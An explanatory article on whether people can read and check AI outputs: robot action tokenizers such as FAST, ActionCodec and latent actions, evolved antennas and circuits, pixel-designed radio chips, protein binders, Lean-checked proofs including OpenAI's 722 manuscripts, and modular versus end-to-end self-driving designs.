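FAST's rounding errors are small, but when tokens describe changes in position, each error shifts every later position. In *ActionCodec2*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) encoded and decoded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and replayed the results without correction. FAST reproduced single actions to within 1 mm, but the arm drifted by about 40 mm per episode, and 90% of the replays succeeded.

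The ActionCodec2 tokenizer has no neural network either, but its encoder tracks where the decoder would have put the arm. Suppose the available steps are multiples of 10 mm, the tolerance is 5 mm, and the arm makes three movements of 3.4 mm. Rounding each one separately gives 0, 0, 0, so the arm stays still when it should have moved 10.2 mm. ActionCodec2 adds the leftover error to the next movement before rounding, which gives 0, 10, 0 and leaves the arm 0.2 mm short. In the replay test, this kept the drift below 5 mm, and 97% of replays succeeded.

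It also takes very few symbols. If the possible movements in one step span a range Δ and the tolerance is ε, the number of steps needed along one axis is

*N* = ⌈1 + Δ/(2ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. An arm that can move 80 mm either way in one step, with a tolerance of 5 mm, needs 17. Dong and colleagues prove that no decoder that reads one symbol per step can guarantee the tolerance with fewer. A lossless compression step then merges symbols that often occur together, so here too a token can cover several coordinates.

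Decoding the middle step of the example gives 10 mm, although the demonstration moved only 3.4 mm at that moment. The running total is still reliable. The guarantee applies to encoding a known path, so when the network generates tokens for a new scene, the resulting path can still miss the cup.

### Learned codebooks

The tokenizers described so far use training data at most to scale the numbers and choose which symbols to merge. A vector-quantized tokenizer also learns what its symbols stand for. An encoder network compresses a stretch of movement into a vector, and the tokenizer finds the closest match in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The token is that entry's number. A second codebook can then encode the difference between the original vector and the chosen entry, and so on. To decode, the software adds up the chosen entries and passes the sum to a second network, which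 outputs the movement.

In *VQ-VLA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues replace OpenVLA's bins with a tokenizer of this kind, which has four codebooks of 256 entries each. *TOAST* (2026), which uses this tokenizer for comparison, reports that it encodes a ten-step chunk in 8 tokens, where bins take 70. Tokens 0 to 255 belong to the first codebook, 256 to 511 to the second, and so on, so a reader can tell from a token's number which codebook it came from. But to find out what entry 17 does, they have to run the decoder network, and the answer changes with the other tokens, just as the effect of one number in the toy steering network changed with the rest of the vector.

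A codebook's numbering has no built-in order, so entries 17 and 18 may be unrelated, whereas with bins, tokens 31,808 and 31,809 stand for neighbouring movements. *ActionPiece* (2026) presents a tokenizer with an extra training signal meant to preserve physical order among its codes.

People can describe the structure of some learned tokenizers in general terms. Liu and colleagues trained their tokenizer, OAT, while randomly hiding the last tokens of each sequence from the decoder, so the encoder had to put the most important information first. The first token gives a rough movement, and up to seven more refine it. A reader knows that the first token is the coarsest, but still has to decode it to see which way the arm moves.

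The meaning of a token also depends on the robot in ActionCodec, an earlier, learned tokenizer from some of the people behind ActionCodec2. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to encode one second of movement from a WidowX arm, then decoded the tokens for three other robot set-ups. The movements looked alike, though the arms were different.

So an output made of discrete symbols is not necessarily an interpretable one. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) offers a rough measurement. It describes classifiers that had to guess the verb of a robot's action from the token numbers alone. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed verbs against false guesses and counts every verb equally. Bins scored 43.1, FAST 34.8 and a learned codebook 34.8, while the original continuous movements scored 53.0. All three ways of making tokens hid some of the verb, and in this test the written FAST code hid as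 much as the learned one. A classifier can pick up patterns that no person would notice, so even 43.1 doesn't mean that someone could read the verb off the bins. (Looking for meaningful features inside the VLA itself is a separate line of research.)

### What the benchmark scores compare

The case for learned tokenizers is performance. ActionCodec reached 95.5% on LIBERO with SmolVLM2-2.2B, a vision-language model that had no earlier robot training, and 97.4% with a variant that predicts blocks of tokens in parallel. These are averages over four groups of ten tasks with 50 trials per task. Two studies that each used one policy network for all their tokenizers give very different numbers on tasks from the same benchmark:

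| Tokenizer | Dong and colleagues, SmolVLM2-2.2B | Liu and colleagues, another policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | 53.4% (8 steps at a time) | 14.4% |
| FAST | 90.6% (20 steps) | 23.0% |
| Earlier learned tokenizer | 82.6% (MiniVLA, 8 steps) | 48.2% (QueST) |
| The study's own | 95.5% (ActionCodec, 20 steps) | 56.3% (OAT) |

In the second column, every network predicted 32 steps and carried out 16. FAST scores higher than an earlier learned tokenizer in one study and lower than one in the other, and its own score differs by a factor of four between the studies. The policy network, its earlier training and the chunk length all differ between the columns, so nobody can attribute the difference to the tokenizer.

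Chunk lengths also differ within the first column, and they strongly affect the scores. The score for bins fell from 53.4% to 3.5% when the network had to predict 20 steps instead of 8. The tokenizer's training data matters too. ActionCodec learned from several robots, and without the extra data and per-robot settings, its score dropped to 92.0%, not far above FAST. Wang and colleagues saw a much larger effect on LIBERO-90, a group of 90 short tasks. OpenVLA scored 73.53% with bins. With a learned tokenizer, it scored 14.38% when the tokenizer had trained on one simulated dataset and 80.98% when it had trained on two. Results labelled "FAST" can also come from different versions of the tokenizer. *TOAST* includes both the public version, with a vocabulary from many kinds of robot, and one rebuilt from the same data as its own tokenizer.

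In a narrower but more controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues removed only the hiding of tokens from OAT's training. Its LIBERO score fell from 56.3% to 35.2%, which is good evidence that the ordering helps. The ActionCodec2 experiments favor a written tokenizer over learned ones, whereas ActionCodec's favored a learned one. With the same VLA for every tokenizer, the written one scored 98.2% on LIBERO, ahead of FAST and of the learned OAT, X-Tokenizer and ActionCodec. In each case the winning tokenizer's designers reported the results, but they give little reason to think that good performance requires an unreadable code.

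### Continuous motion without tokens

In other VLAs, a part of the network called an action expert produces the numbers directly instead of outputting tokens, usually by flow matching or the closely related diffusion method. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues) describes the version in π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

In training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and random noise *ω* of the same size and mixes them:

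mixture = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*, with *τ* between 0 and 1.

The network receives a mixture of noise and movement, along with the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and removes that difference in small steps. If the right value for one joint is 0.5 and the noise is −0.3, the difference is 0.8, so a perfect network taking ten steps would add 0.08 each time and arrive at 0.5.

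Some robot models don't use tokens, but start with random values and refine them into a sequence of joint angles or gripper coordinates. The intermediate values have the same format as the finished ones, but the robot never carries them out. The finished sequence is as readable as the output of any other design, and a separate checker can test or rank it before the arm moves. Different random starting values can lead to different movements for the same scene and instruction.

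The action expert is much faster. Pertsch and colleagues report that π0 takes about 100 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, while π0-FAST takes 750 because it generates 30 to 60 tokens one at a time through a larger network. But π0 often failed to follow instructions in their tests. Driess and colleagues show it picking up a piece of trash when told to clear away a spoon.

Driess and colleagues addressed this by training on both kinds of output at once. The main network learns to predict FAST tokens, while the action expert learns to produce continuous movement from the main network's internal vectors. The expert's errors do not change the main network's weights. In deployment, only the expert produces movement.

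X-Tokenizer takes the same approach with learned tokens, using four levels of codes. Extra training signals push the first level to capture the broad intent of a movement and align the encoder's vectors with those of a vision-language model, while the other three levels hold the fine detail. The VLA learns to predict these tokens alongside the continuous movement. Engineers then switch off both the tokenizer and the part of the network that predicts its tokens, so the working robot produces no codes to interpret, even for someone who knows what every first-level code means.

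The tokens still affect what the robot does, because they shaped the vectors that the action expert uses. In an experiment in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), changing only the training tokens, from FAST to a learned code, raised average progress on four real-robot tasks from 29.3% to 48.1%, although a flow-matching expert produced all the movements. Kang and colleagues found a smaller gain for X-Tokenizer over FAST, from 73.0% to 77.4% on seven real tasks, but with ten runs per task, that gap could be chance. A plain four-level code without the extra signals scored 69.1%, below FAST, so learning the code did not help by itself.

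### Latent actions

All of these methods need recordings that include the robot's commands, which most video lacks. A latent action model avoids this requirement by learning its own representation of actions. One network takes two successive states of a scene and outputs a vector *z*, the latent action. Another network predicts the second state from the first state and *z*. Training both together forces *z* to encode what changed between the two states.

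The resulting values of *z* represent changes but have no link to any motor. In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) then add that link by training a decoder to turn *z* into physical commands, using a small share of the data, 5% or even 1%, that includes logged commands. On the robot, a policy network chooses *z* and the decoder turns it into a command.

A latent action is the hardest of these outputs to read because it is a latent representation of a result, not a movement. Ki and colleagues searched for different ways to produce the same result in a simulated cube task, and found at least two substantially different command sequences for 95% of the results they sampled. An observer therefore can't tell from *z* alone which sequence the arm will use, but the prediction network can show what change *z* represents in a given state.

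That change may also be impossible from the robot's current state. If a latent action came from a video in which the gripper held a cube and moved it left, an empty gripper can't produce the same result. Ki and colleagues took latent actions from one state and searched for commands that would achieve them from another. They found none in 73% of cases, though a longer search might have found some. Their deployed decoder takes only *z* as input, not the state of the scene, so it outputs a command whether or not the change is possible. With the empty gripper, the robot would receive ordinary motor commands in the usual units, but the cube would not move.

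## When AI designs an object or a proof, can people read the result?

People can examine an AI-designed antenna, chip or proof before they rely on it. They have less time to check a command to a robot arm, which has already moved by the time anyone notices that the command was useless.

People can read a design if they can tell from the system's output what the object is, such as where each wire goes. They test it by comparing its behaviour with what it is supposed to do. They understand it if they can explain how its parts produce that behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing one part. People can read a design and test it thoroughly without understanding it, as several cases below show.

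| Design | Output | What turns the output into the object | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft antenna | A short program | A written interpreter, then a workshop | Simulation, then measurement |
| Tone-detecting circuit | 1,800 bits | A configurable chip | Measurement on the chip itself |
| Radio chip | A grid of pixels | A chip factory | Simulation, partly by a network, then measurement |
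| Protein | A string of letters | Cells and physics | Prediction by a network, then laboratory tests |
| Formal proof | Text in the language Lean | A written program | A small written checker, plus people who read the statement |

### An antenna written as a program

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) put three satellites, each about half a metre across, into orbit in March 2006. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, describe how they evolved an antenna for it. The genotype was a small program with only four commands. One adds a piece of wire in the current direction, and the others turn that direction about the x, y or z axis. A two-command program might be:

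`rotate-y(0.5236) forward(1.0, 0.032)`

Anyone could follow the interpreter's rules by hand. It starts with a vertical wire 0.4 cm long. The first command tilts the direction of the next wire by 0.5236 radians (30 degrees). The second adds a wire 1 cm long and 0.032 cm in radius, so its far end is 0.5 cm to the side and about 1.27 cm up. The interpreter then copies this arm three times, at quarter turns around the vertical axis.

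The winning program was harder to read than the wire it described. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between two wires, but the program sometimes used up to a dozen in a row, because evolution selected programs for the shape they produced, regardless of their length.

A standard electromagnetic simulator, NEC4, analysed each candidate. The score was the product of three penalties, one for signal reflected back at the antenna's connection, one for weak signal in the required directions, and one that grew with the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum. Because workshops cannot bend wire exactly, the software simulated each antenna several times with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score.

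To save time, the team simulated the satellite's surface as an infinite metal plate, so they needed to test a physical prototype in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes. The prototype met the requirement for signal strength but reflected slightly more of the signal than the limit allowed. Lohn and colleagues attributed the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to fix it.

A contractor also designed an antenna for the mission by hand, using four wires wound into a helix. Each satellite carries two antennas, so Linden, Hornby and colleagues compared pairs on a mock-up of the spacecraft. Two contractor antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months and the contractor's about five. However, the contractor had aimed for a pattern with more signal at low angles, which the mission managers also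 accepted, so part of the gap may reflect different goals.

Then NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the satellites also needed to send signals straight up. The engineers knew this ruled out the evolved antenna, because four identical arms arranged symmetrically produce no signal in that direction. They switched to a single arm, changed the scoring, and within a month had a prototype of the new antenna, which flew on the mission.

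The engineers understood part of the design. The chamber test had shown that the signal fell off steeply near the vertical, which didn't matter for the original orbit, and the symmetry of the arms explained this drop. Symmetry doesn't explain why an arm bends by one angle instead of another, though, and the search established only that these bends scored better than the others it tried. Lohn and colleagues called the shape organic-looking and thought an expert would probably not have produced it.

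### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a circuit that software can rearrange, instead of a simulator. The experiment used a corner of the chip with 100 cells. For each cell, 18 bits set its logic function and its connections to its four neighbours, for a total of 1,800 bits. The chip's design fixes what each bit does, so a reader can draw the complete circuit from the bits.

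The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Many people thought the task was impossible. The circuit had no clock, and its cells each respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone repeats every 0.1 milliseconds, which is at least 20,000 times longer.

For each of 50 candidates per generation, a computer loaded the bits onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An electronic component added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was

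score = 1/10 × |*k*₁ × (total for 1 kHz) − *k*₂ × (total for 10 kHz)|.

Thompson chose the almost equal constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that only passed the input to the output would score zero. The best early circuits did little more than this. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, and by the end the output switched cleanly between the two voltages.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path that led to the output, and only about half the cells and wires were on one. Next, a program picked cells at random and clamped each one, fixing its output at 0 or 1. It released the cell if performance fell and otherwise left it clamped. In the end, 32 cells remained that he could not clamp without hurting performance.

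Some of those 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top-left corner, caused stray pulses or a small delay. Another cell computed a value that was not used, yet clamping it severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across a range of about 10 °C centred near 31 °C, which the laboratory had gone through during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. At 23.5 °C, with the windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. He could explain this in general terms. Without a clock, the circuit's only measure of time was the speed of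 its own components, which changes with temperature.

When Thompson moved the best circuit to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although the bits were the same. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

The documentation of the bits described the wiring and the logic correctly, but a logic gate is a group of transistors that behaves like its textbook description only under certain conditions. Engineers keep to those conditions by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts affect each other, and often giving them a shared clock. Thompson's search had no such limits, so it could use any physical effect that raised the score.

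The antenna team did not have this problem because it scored designs in a simulator, NEC4. Physical effects that NEC4 left out could not change an antenna's score, so a candidate could not gain from them. However, an antenna could score well because of an error in the simulator, a risk that Thompson avoided by testing circuits on a real chip. He planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would score well. About 25 years later, Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* reported no known mainstream use for evolved hardware, though chipmakers use the tiny differences between chips to give each one a unique identifier.

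### Radio chips drawn in pixels

In chips that send and receive radio signals, the shape of the metal matters as much as the transistors because it guides the waves. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes, such as spirals, and adjust their dimensions. Karahan and colleagues, from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, instead let software choose the shape (*Nature Communications*, December 2024). They divide an area of the chip into pixels, and the software chooses which are metal and which are empty.

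Anyone can read such a grid, since a filled pixel means metal at that spot. But even a 20-by-20 grid has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, and a full electromagnetic simulation of each candidate takes too long for a wide search. The group trained a network to predict a pattern's electrical behaviour, and the search uses these predictions to decide which patterns to keep.

This network is a learned simulator, not a learned decoder. If its prediction is wrong, the pixels still stand for the same piece of metal, but the chip performs differently than the designers expected. Searching thousands of patterns also tends to select those whose performance the network overestimates. The group built and measured some of its designs, and these measurements don't share the network's errors.

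Sengupta told The Engineer that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." An engineer can point to a coil in a conventional layout and explain what it contributes, but no single region of these AI-designed patterns has an obvious function. He also said that the software sometimes produces faulty arrangements that people have to correct, so people can evidently recognise some failures even though they can't explain why the successful designs work.

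A later project suggests that this problem can arise without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes an algorithm developed by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. It starts from a recognisable shape, such as a spiral, and flips pixels at random across as many as seven layers of metal. After each flip, it runs a full simulation and keeps the change only if performance improves. The algorithm uses no neural network or training data. Chenna estimated that generating enough data to train a neural network would take decades, because a single component in one of his designs has about 10³²⁴ possible layouts.

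A commercial factory made the chips, and the amplifiers among them reached over 30% power efficiency, according to Gruet's article for the university. But Chenna said he could not explain why the shapes work, and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, said the same.

A learned simulator therefore can't be the only reason people fail to understand these designs. Thompson's circuit and the ST5 antenna also came from searches without neural networks. A more likely reason is that an engineer adds a coil for a purpose, while a search keeps a randomly flipped pixel only because the flip improved the score. Many such changes together may work for reasons that nobody has ever had to put into words.

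Since 2024, software has taken over more of the design. *End-to-End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025), from the Princeton group, adds a learning program that chooses the circuit's overall arrangement and component values before a second program generates the metal shapes. The group again reports measurements on finished chips. In 2026 Sengupta described a diffusion model that generates a structure ready for manufacture, in an article summarised in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. He claims that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Other researchers have adopted the combination of networks and evolutionary search, including Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*.

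Engineers who choose the arrangement themselves know at least what each block is for, but when software chooses the arrangement as well, they have to work out each block's purpose from the finished layout.

### Proteins, where physics is the decoder

Some of these methods come from biology. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*, Mengdi Wang, who works with Sengupta, names RFdiffusion, a model for designing proteins, as a main technique for a new chip project.

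A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, each with its own letter. A chemist can therefore read a designed sequence and know exactly which molecule to make. A laboratory usually orders a matching gene and puts it into cells, which build the chain according to the genetic code, a fixed table that biologists have known since the 1960s.

The protein's function depends largely on the shape its chain folds into. The laws of physics determine that shape, not rules written by an engineer or learned in training. Applying those laws directly to a whole protein takes enormous amounts of computing, so researchers instead use networks such as AlphaFold, which learned from known proteins to predict a shape from a sequence. As with the learned simulator for radio chips, an incorrect prediction doesn't change the real object, in this case how the protein folds, but it may lead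 people to make the wrong candidate.

In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa and colleagues (2025) use such a network both to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, and to check the designs. BindCraft repeatedly adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold predicts that it will fold and attach to the target. A second network then rewrites parts of the sequence, and the software predicts the structure again and discards designs that look poor. Researchers make the remaining designs in the laboratory and measure whether they bind.

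The success rate ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. These figures count only designs that had passed the computer's checks, so for the hardest target, about nine in ten approved designs failed in the laboratory. This may be because closely related networks designed and checked the proteins, so an error common to both could go undetected in every round. The binding measurement doesn't share that error, but it tests only binding under laboratory conditions, not whether a protein would be safe or useful as a medicine.

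Biologists are more likely to understand a designed binder than radio engineers are to understand a pixel pattern. The predicted structure shows which amino acids should touch the target. A researcher can replace one, predict that binding will weaken, and measure whether it does. This resembles Thompson's clamping, except that the researcher starts with a reason to expect a particular result.

### Proofs that a program can check

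A proof is also a design, but checking it can cover every case. No laboratory can test a protein under all conditions, and the ST5 team measured its antenna only at particular angles and frequencies. A proof about all whole numbers covers infinitely many cases, provided that each step follows from the earlier ones.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A very short example is:

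`theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The part before `:=` states that *n* + 0 equals *n* for every natural number *n*. The part after it is the proof, and `rfl` means that the two sides are equal by definition. Longer proofs use commands that search for missing steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks that derivation against a fixed list of logical rules, rejecting it if any step does not follow.

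The kernel does not need to know where the proof came from. A mathematician, a language model or a random search could have written it. The commands that fill in missing steps can also contain bugs without letting a false proof through, because the kernel checks their results. Nor does Rice's theorem stand in the way, since the kernel has to check only the steps in front of it and does not have to decide by itself whether a statement is true. (Researchers have also used proof methods on neural networks themselves, which is a different and harder problem.)

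People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant. For example, the claim "there is a real number *x* for which 1/*x* = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics but can be proved in one line in Lean, because Lean's standard mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0 so that every division has a value. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but someone who read the statement in the usual way would believe something false.

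Omitting one condition from a formal statement can make it trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, which is nearly 300 years old, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version leaves out the condition that the two numbers are prime, the result is trivial. Contradictory assumptions also make a theorem automatically true, and they are harder to notice. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because no such number exists. The contradiction may be far less obvious in a theorem with twenty technical assumptions.

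To guard against this, mathematicians read the statement and every definition it depends on. They can also prove small test results, for example that at least one object satisfies all the assumptions. They don't have to read the proof itself, which may be many times longer. This saves a lot of reading, but only for results that somebody has formalized.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, about 156 were formalized, and people have to check the other 200 or more by reading them. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain problems,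 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The kernel catches sign errors inside proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faults in proofs, statements, assumptions and citations among the reasons. The kernel could find the faulty proofs, but it could not detect that a statement was the wrong one, and it does not check citations.

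In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a formal proof certificate in Lean. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas from recent papers without proper credit. The experts could be right even if every proof is correct, because a Lean certificate doesn't show where the ideas in a proof came from.

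Checking a proof also doesn't require knowing how the model found it. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, but not the prompts. The company says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. If the claim were false, people would have to revise their view of the model's abilities, but a valid Lean proof would still be valid.

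Besides certainty, mathematicians usually want a proof to show why the result holds and whether the method works elsewhere. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee said a senior colleague opened one of the manuscripts because he had long found its problem interesting. He found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Lee also asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one prominent result and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination. Neither reaction settles whether the proofs are correct. A formal proof in Lean could settle that for a particular statement, but the colleague might find it just as hard to learn from.

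He could still experiment on the proof. If he deleted one assumption from the theorem and ran Lean again, the errors would show him which steps relied on that assumption, much as clamping a cell showed whether Thompson's circuit depended on it. But to find out whether the theorem is still true without the assumption, he would need a new proof or a counterexample.

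## What changed when self-driving cars gave up interfaces between modules?

Engineers who investigate a crash would like to change one quantity in the car's software, rerun the software and see whether the car would have braked. This is easy only if somebody has defined that quantity.

For about twenty years, most self-driving cars had many such quantities. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual design as a chain of separate modules with carefully specified interfaces. They say the industry turned towards end-to-end networks in 2024 and 2025.

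### A cyclist in a modular car

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a cyclist is riding 20 metres ahead in the same lane. A modular system works through the scene in four steps:

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects. One entry reads "cyclist, 20 m ahead, 5 m/s".
2. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. At a constant speed, the cyclist will be 10 m further along after two seconds.
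3. Planning software chooses a trajectory for the car, such as slowing down and staying in the lane.
4. Control software converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

The planner can be as simple as one formula. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than twenty years old, computes

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*m*/*s*)²).

*v* is the car's speed and *s* is the gap to whatever is ahead. Engineers choose the target speed *v*₀, the safety margin *m*, the acceleration limit *a* and the exponent, which is 4 here. With a target of 12.5 m/s, a margin of 20 m and a limit of 1 m/s², the cyclist at 20 m gives 1 − 0.41 − 1 = −0.41, so the car slows gently. If the gap shrinks to 10 m, the result is −3.41, so the car brakes firmly.

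Suppose the car hits the cyclist, and the log shows that it sped up beforehand. An engineer can read the log stage by stage. If the object list put the cyclist at 40 m, the formula gives +0.34, which explains the acceleration. Entering the true distance into the formula confirms that the car would have slowed. If the distance was right but the predicted path led off the road, the fault is in prediction. If the plan was to slow down and the car didn't, the engineer checks the control software and the brakes.

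This narrows the search but doesn't always finish it. The perception module is usually a network, so the log doesn't show why it computed 40 m. The list may also have been correct but missing something that mattered. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label. If the cyclist glanced over her shoulder just before swerving, the camera may have recorded the glance, but the planner would not have received it.

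### The same cyclist in an end-to-end car

PilotNet, the NVIDIA network that computes a turning radius from a camera image, produces no list of objects. After a collision with a cyclist, its log would contain the images and the steering values. A value of 0 would show that it steered straight ahead, but no entry would show whether the network had missed the cyclist, misjudged her distance or treated her as part of the road.

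In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues tried to recover some of this. Five of PilotNet's layers produce grids whose numbers correspond to regions of the image. The method averages the grids within each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the one below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image. The result is bright where activity was high in every layer.

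They then tested whether these areas affected the steering. They shifted the pixels in and around the bright areas sideways while leaving the rest of the image in place, then shifted only the background for comparison. Across 200 images, shifting the bright areas changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background changed it far less.

Such a test could show that the cyclist's pixels influenced the steering, but not whether the network responded to her as an obstacle or as the edge of the road. Either is possible, since the method highlighted parked cars on a street without lane markings, where the cars mark the edge of the road.

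PilotNet only steered, but in 2024 Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 extended the approach to the whole driving task. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour end-to-end systems, a single network from camera input to vehicle controls replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ code. Tesla's engineers can inspect more than PilotNet's did. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* mentions a tool that reconstructs the scene in 3D and a learned simulator for testing new driving models. With these, engineers can move the cyclist slightly and watch what the car does, but they still have to infer the reason from its behaviour.

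### Tesla's case for end-to-end driving

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving software, set out the company's reasons in a post that Teslarati summarises. One is that values are hard to write down as rules. His examples include a car deciding whether to drive through a puddle or avoid it by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A hand-written planner needs a penalty for driving through the puddle, another for each metre in the oncoming lane, and others for every similar choice. Elluswamy argues that a network trained on human driving learns these trade-offs.

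He also mentions animals near the road, which may intend to cross or stay put. Two animals standing at the roadside have identical entries in a list of types, positions and speeds, even if one is about to run, so the list loses information, as it did with the cyclist's glance.

His third reason is that end-to-end training adjusts every layer, back to the camera input, in response to errors in the car's controls. Training a perception module separately might penalize it equally for misplacing a cyclist in the lane and one in a distant field, even though only the first error affects the driving.

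These reasons differ in how strongly they support removing interfaces. Human driving includes bad habits, and examples of rare emergencies are scarce, so Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage of training in which engineers reward outcomes such as larger safety margins and smoother driving. The engineers must still express some values as numbers to do this. The training argument does not require removing the interfaces either, because modules can be trained together while remaining separate. Bosch can do this with its perception, fusion and planning blocks, as its technology chief Mathias Pillin explained at a conference covered in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, on the junkoyoshidaparis newsletter. The argument about lost information most directly supports giving the planner more than a list.

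### Waymo's objections and its mixed design

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that its early collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain at scale, and that data rather than "brittle human priors" should determine what is relevant. But it also says that the decisions of a network that maps pixels directly to steering are hard to understand.

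Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale at which it operates. The article gives no test results for this, so outsiders can't tell how far short the systems fell or whether a different one would have passed.

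Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described the company's alternative in December 2025. One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Another is a vision-language model that helps with unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, the model can signal that the car should take another route even if the lanes are technically clear. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

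These components pass each other latent embeddings, and Waymo can train the whole model together. The model also outputs readable descriptions of objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these descriptions to run simulations, score driving during training, and check the car's plans on the road, where a separate validation layer examines each trajectory.

Other companies have arrived at similar designs. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes one at General Motors in which the trajectory generator receives both the embeddings and a decoded list of objects. Agarwal, who directs the company's onboard autonomy work, says this keeps the information flow of an end-to-end system while letting engineers inspect and test parts of it.

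All three companies have commercial interests at stake. Tesla has committed to cars that use only cameras, and Nebot and Berrio Perez cite an estimate that Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much per vehicle. Axios points out that Waymo would benefit if regulators demanded the kind of evidence it has spent more than 15 years collecting. General Motors plans to use its one design for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars.

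### When the readable list and the plan disagree

A list of objects helps explain a crash only if the planner used it. Write *e* for the embedding. A design like the one at General Motors then computes

objects = *D*₁(*e*)

trajectory = *D*₂(*e*, objects).

The cyclist's position can affect the trajectory through the list or directly through *e*. If the list correctly puts her at 20 m and a modular car still speeds up, this would point to a fault in the planner, which had the right distance. Here, *D*₂ may have given the list little weight and responded to some pattern in *e* as if the road were open. The car can also brake for the cyclist when the list omits her.

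Training does not rule this out, because it can reward the first decoder for accurate lists and the second for good trajectories without requiring the second to get its information from the first. Engineers can test for dependence by editing the list while holding *e* fixed. If they delete the cyclist and the trajectory stays the same, her entry was not necessary for planning in that scene. If the trajectory changes, the result is harder to interpret, because a list that contradicts the embedding may be unlike any input the planner received in training.

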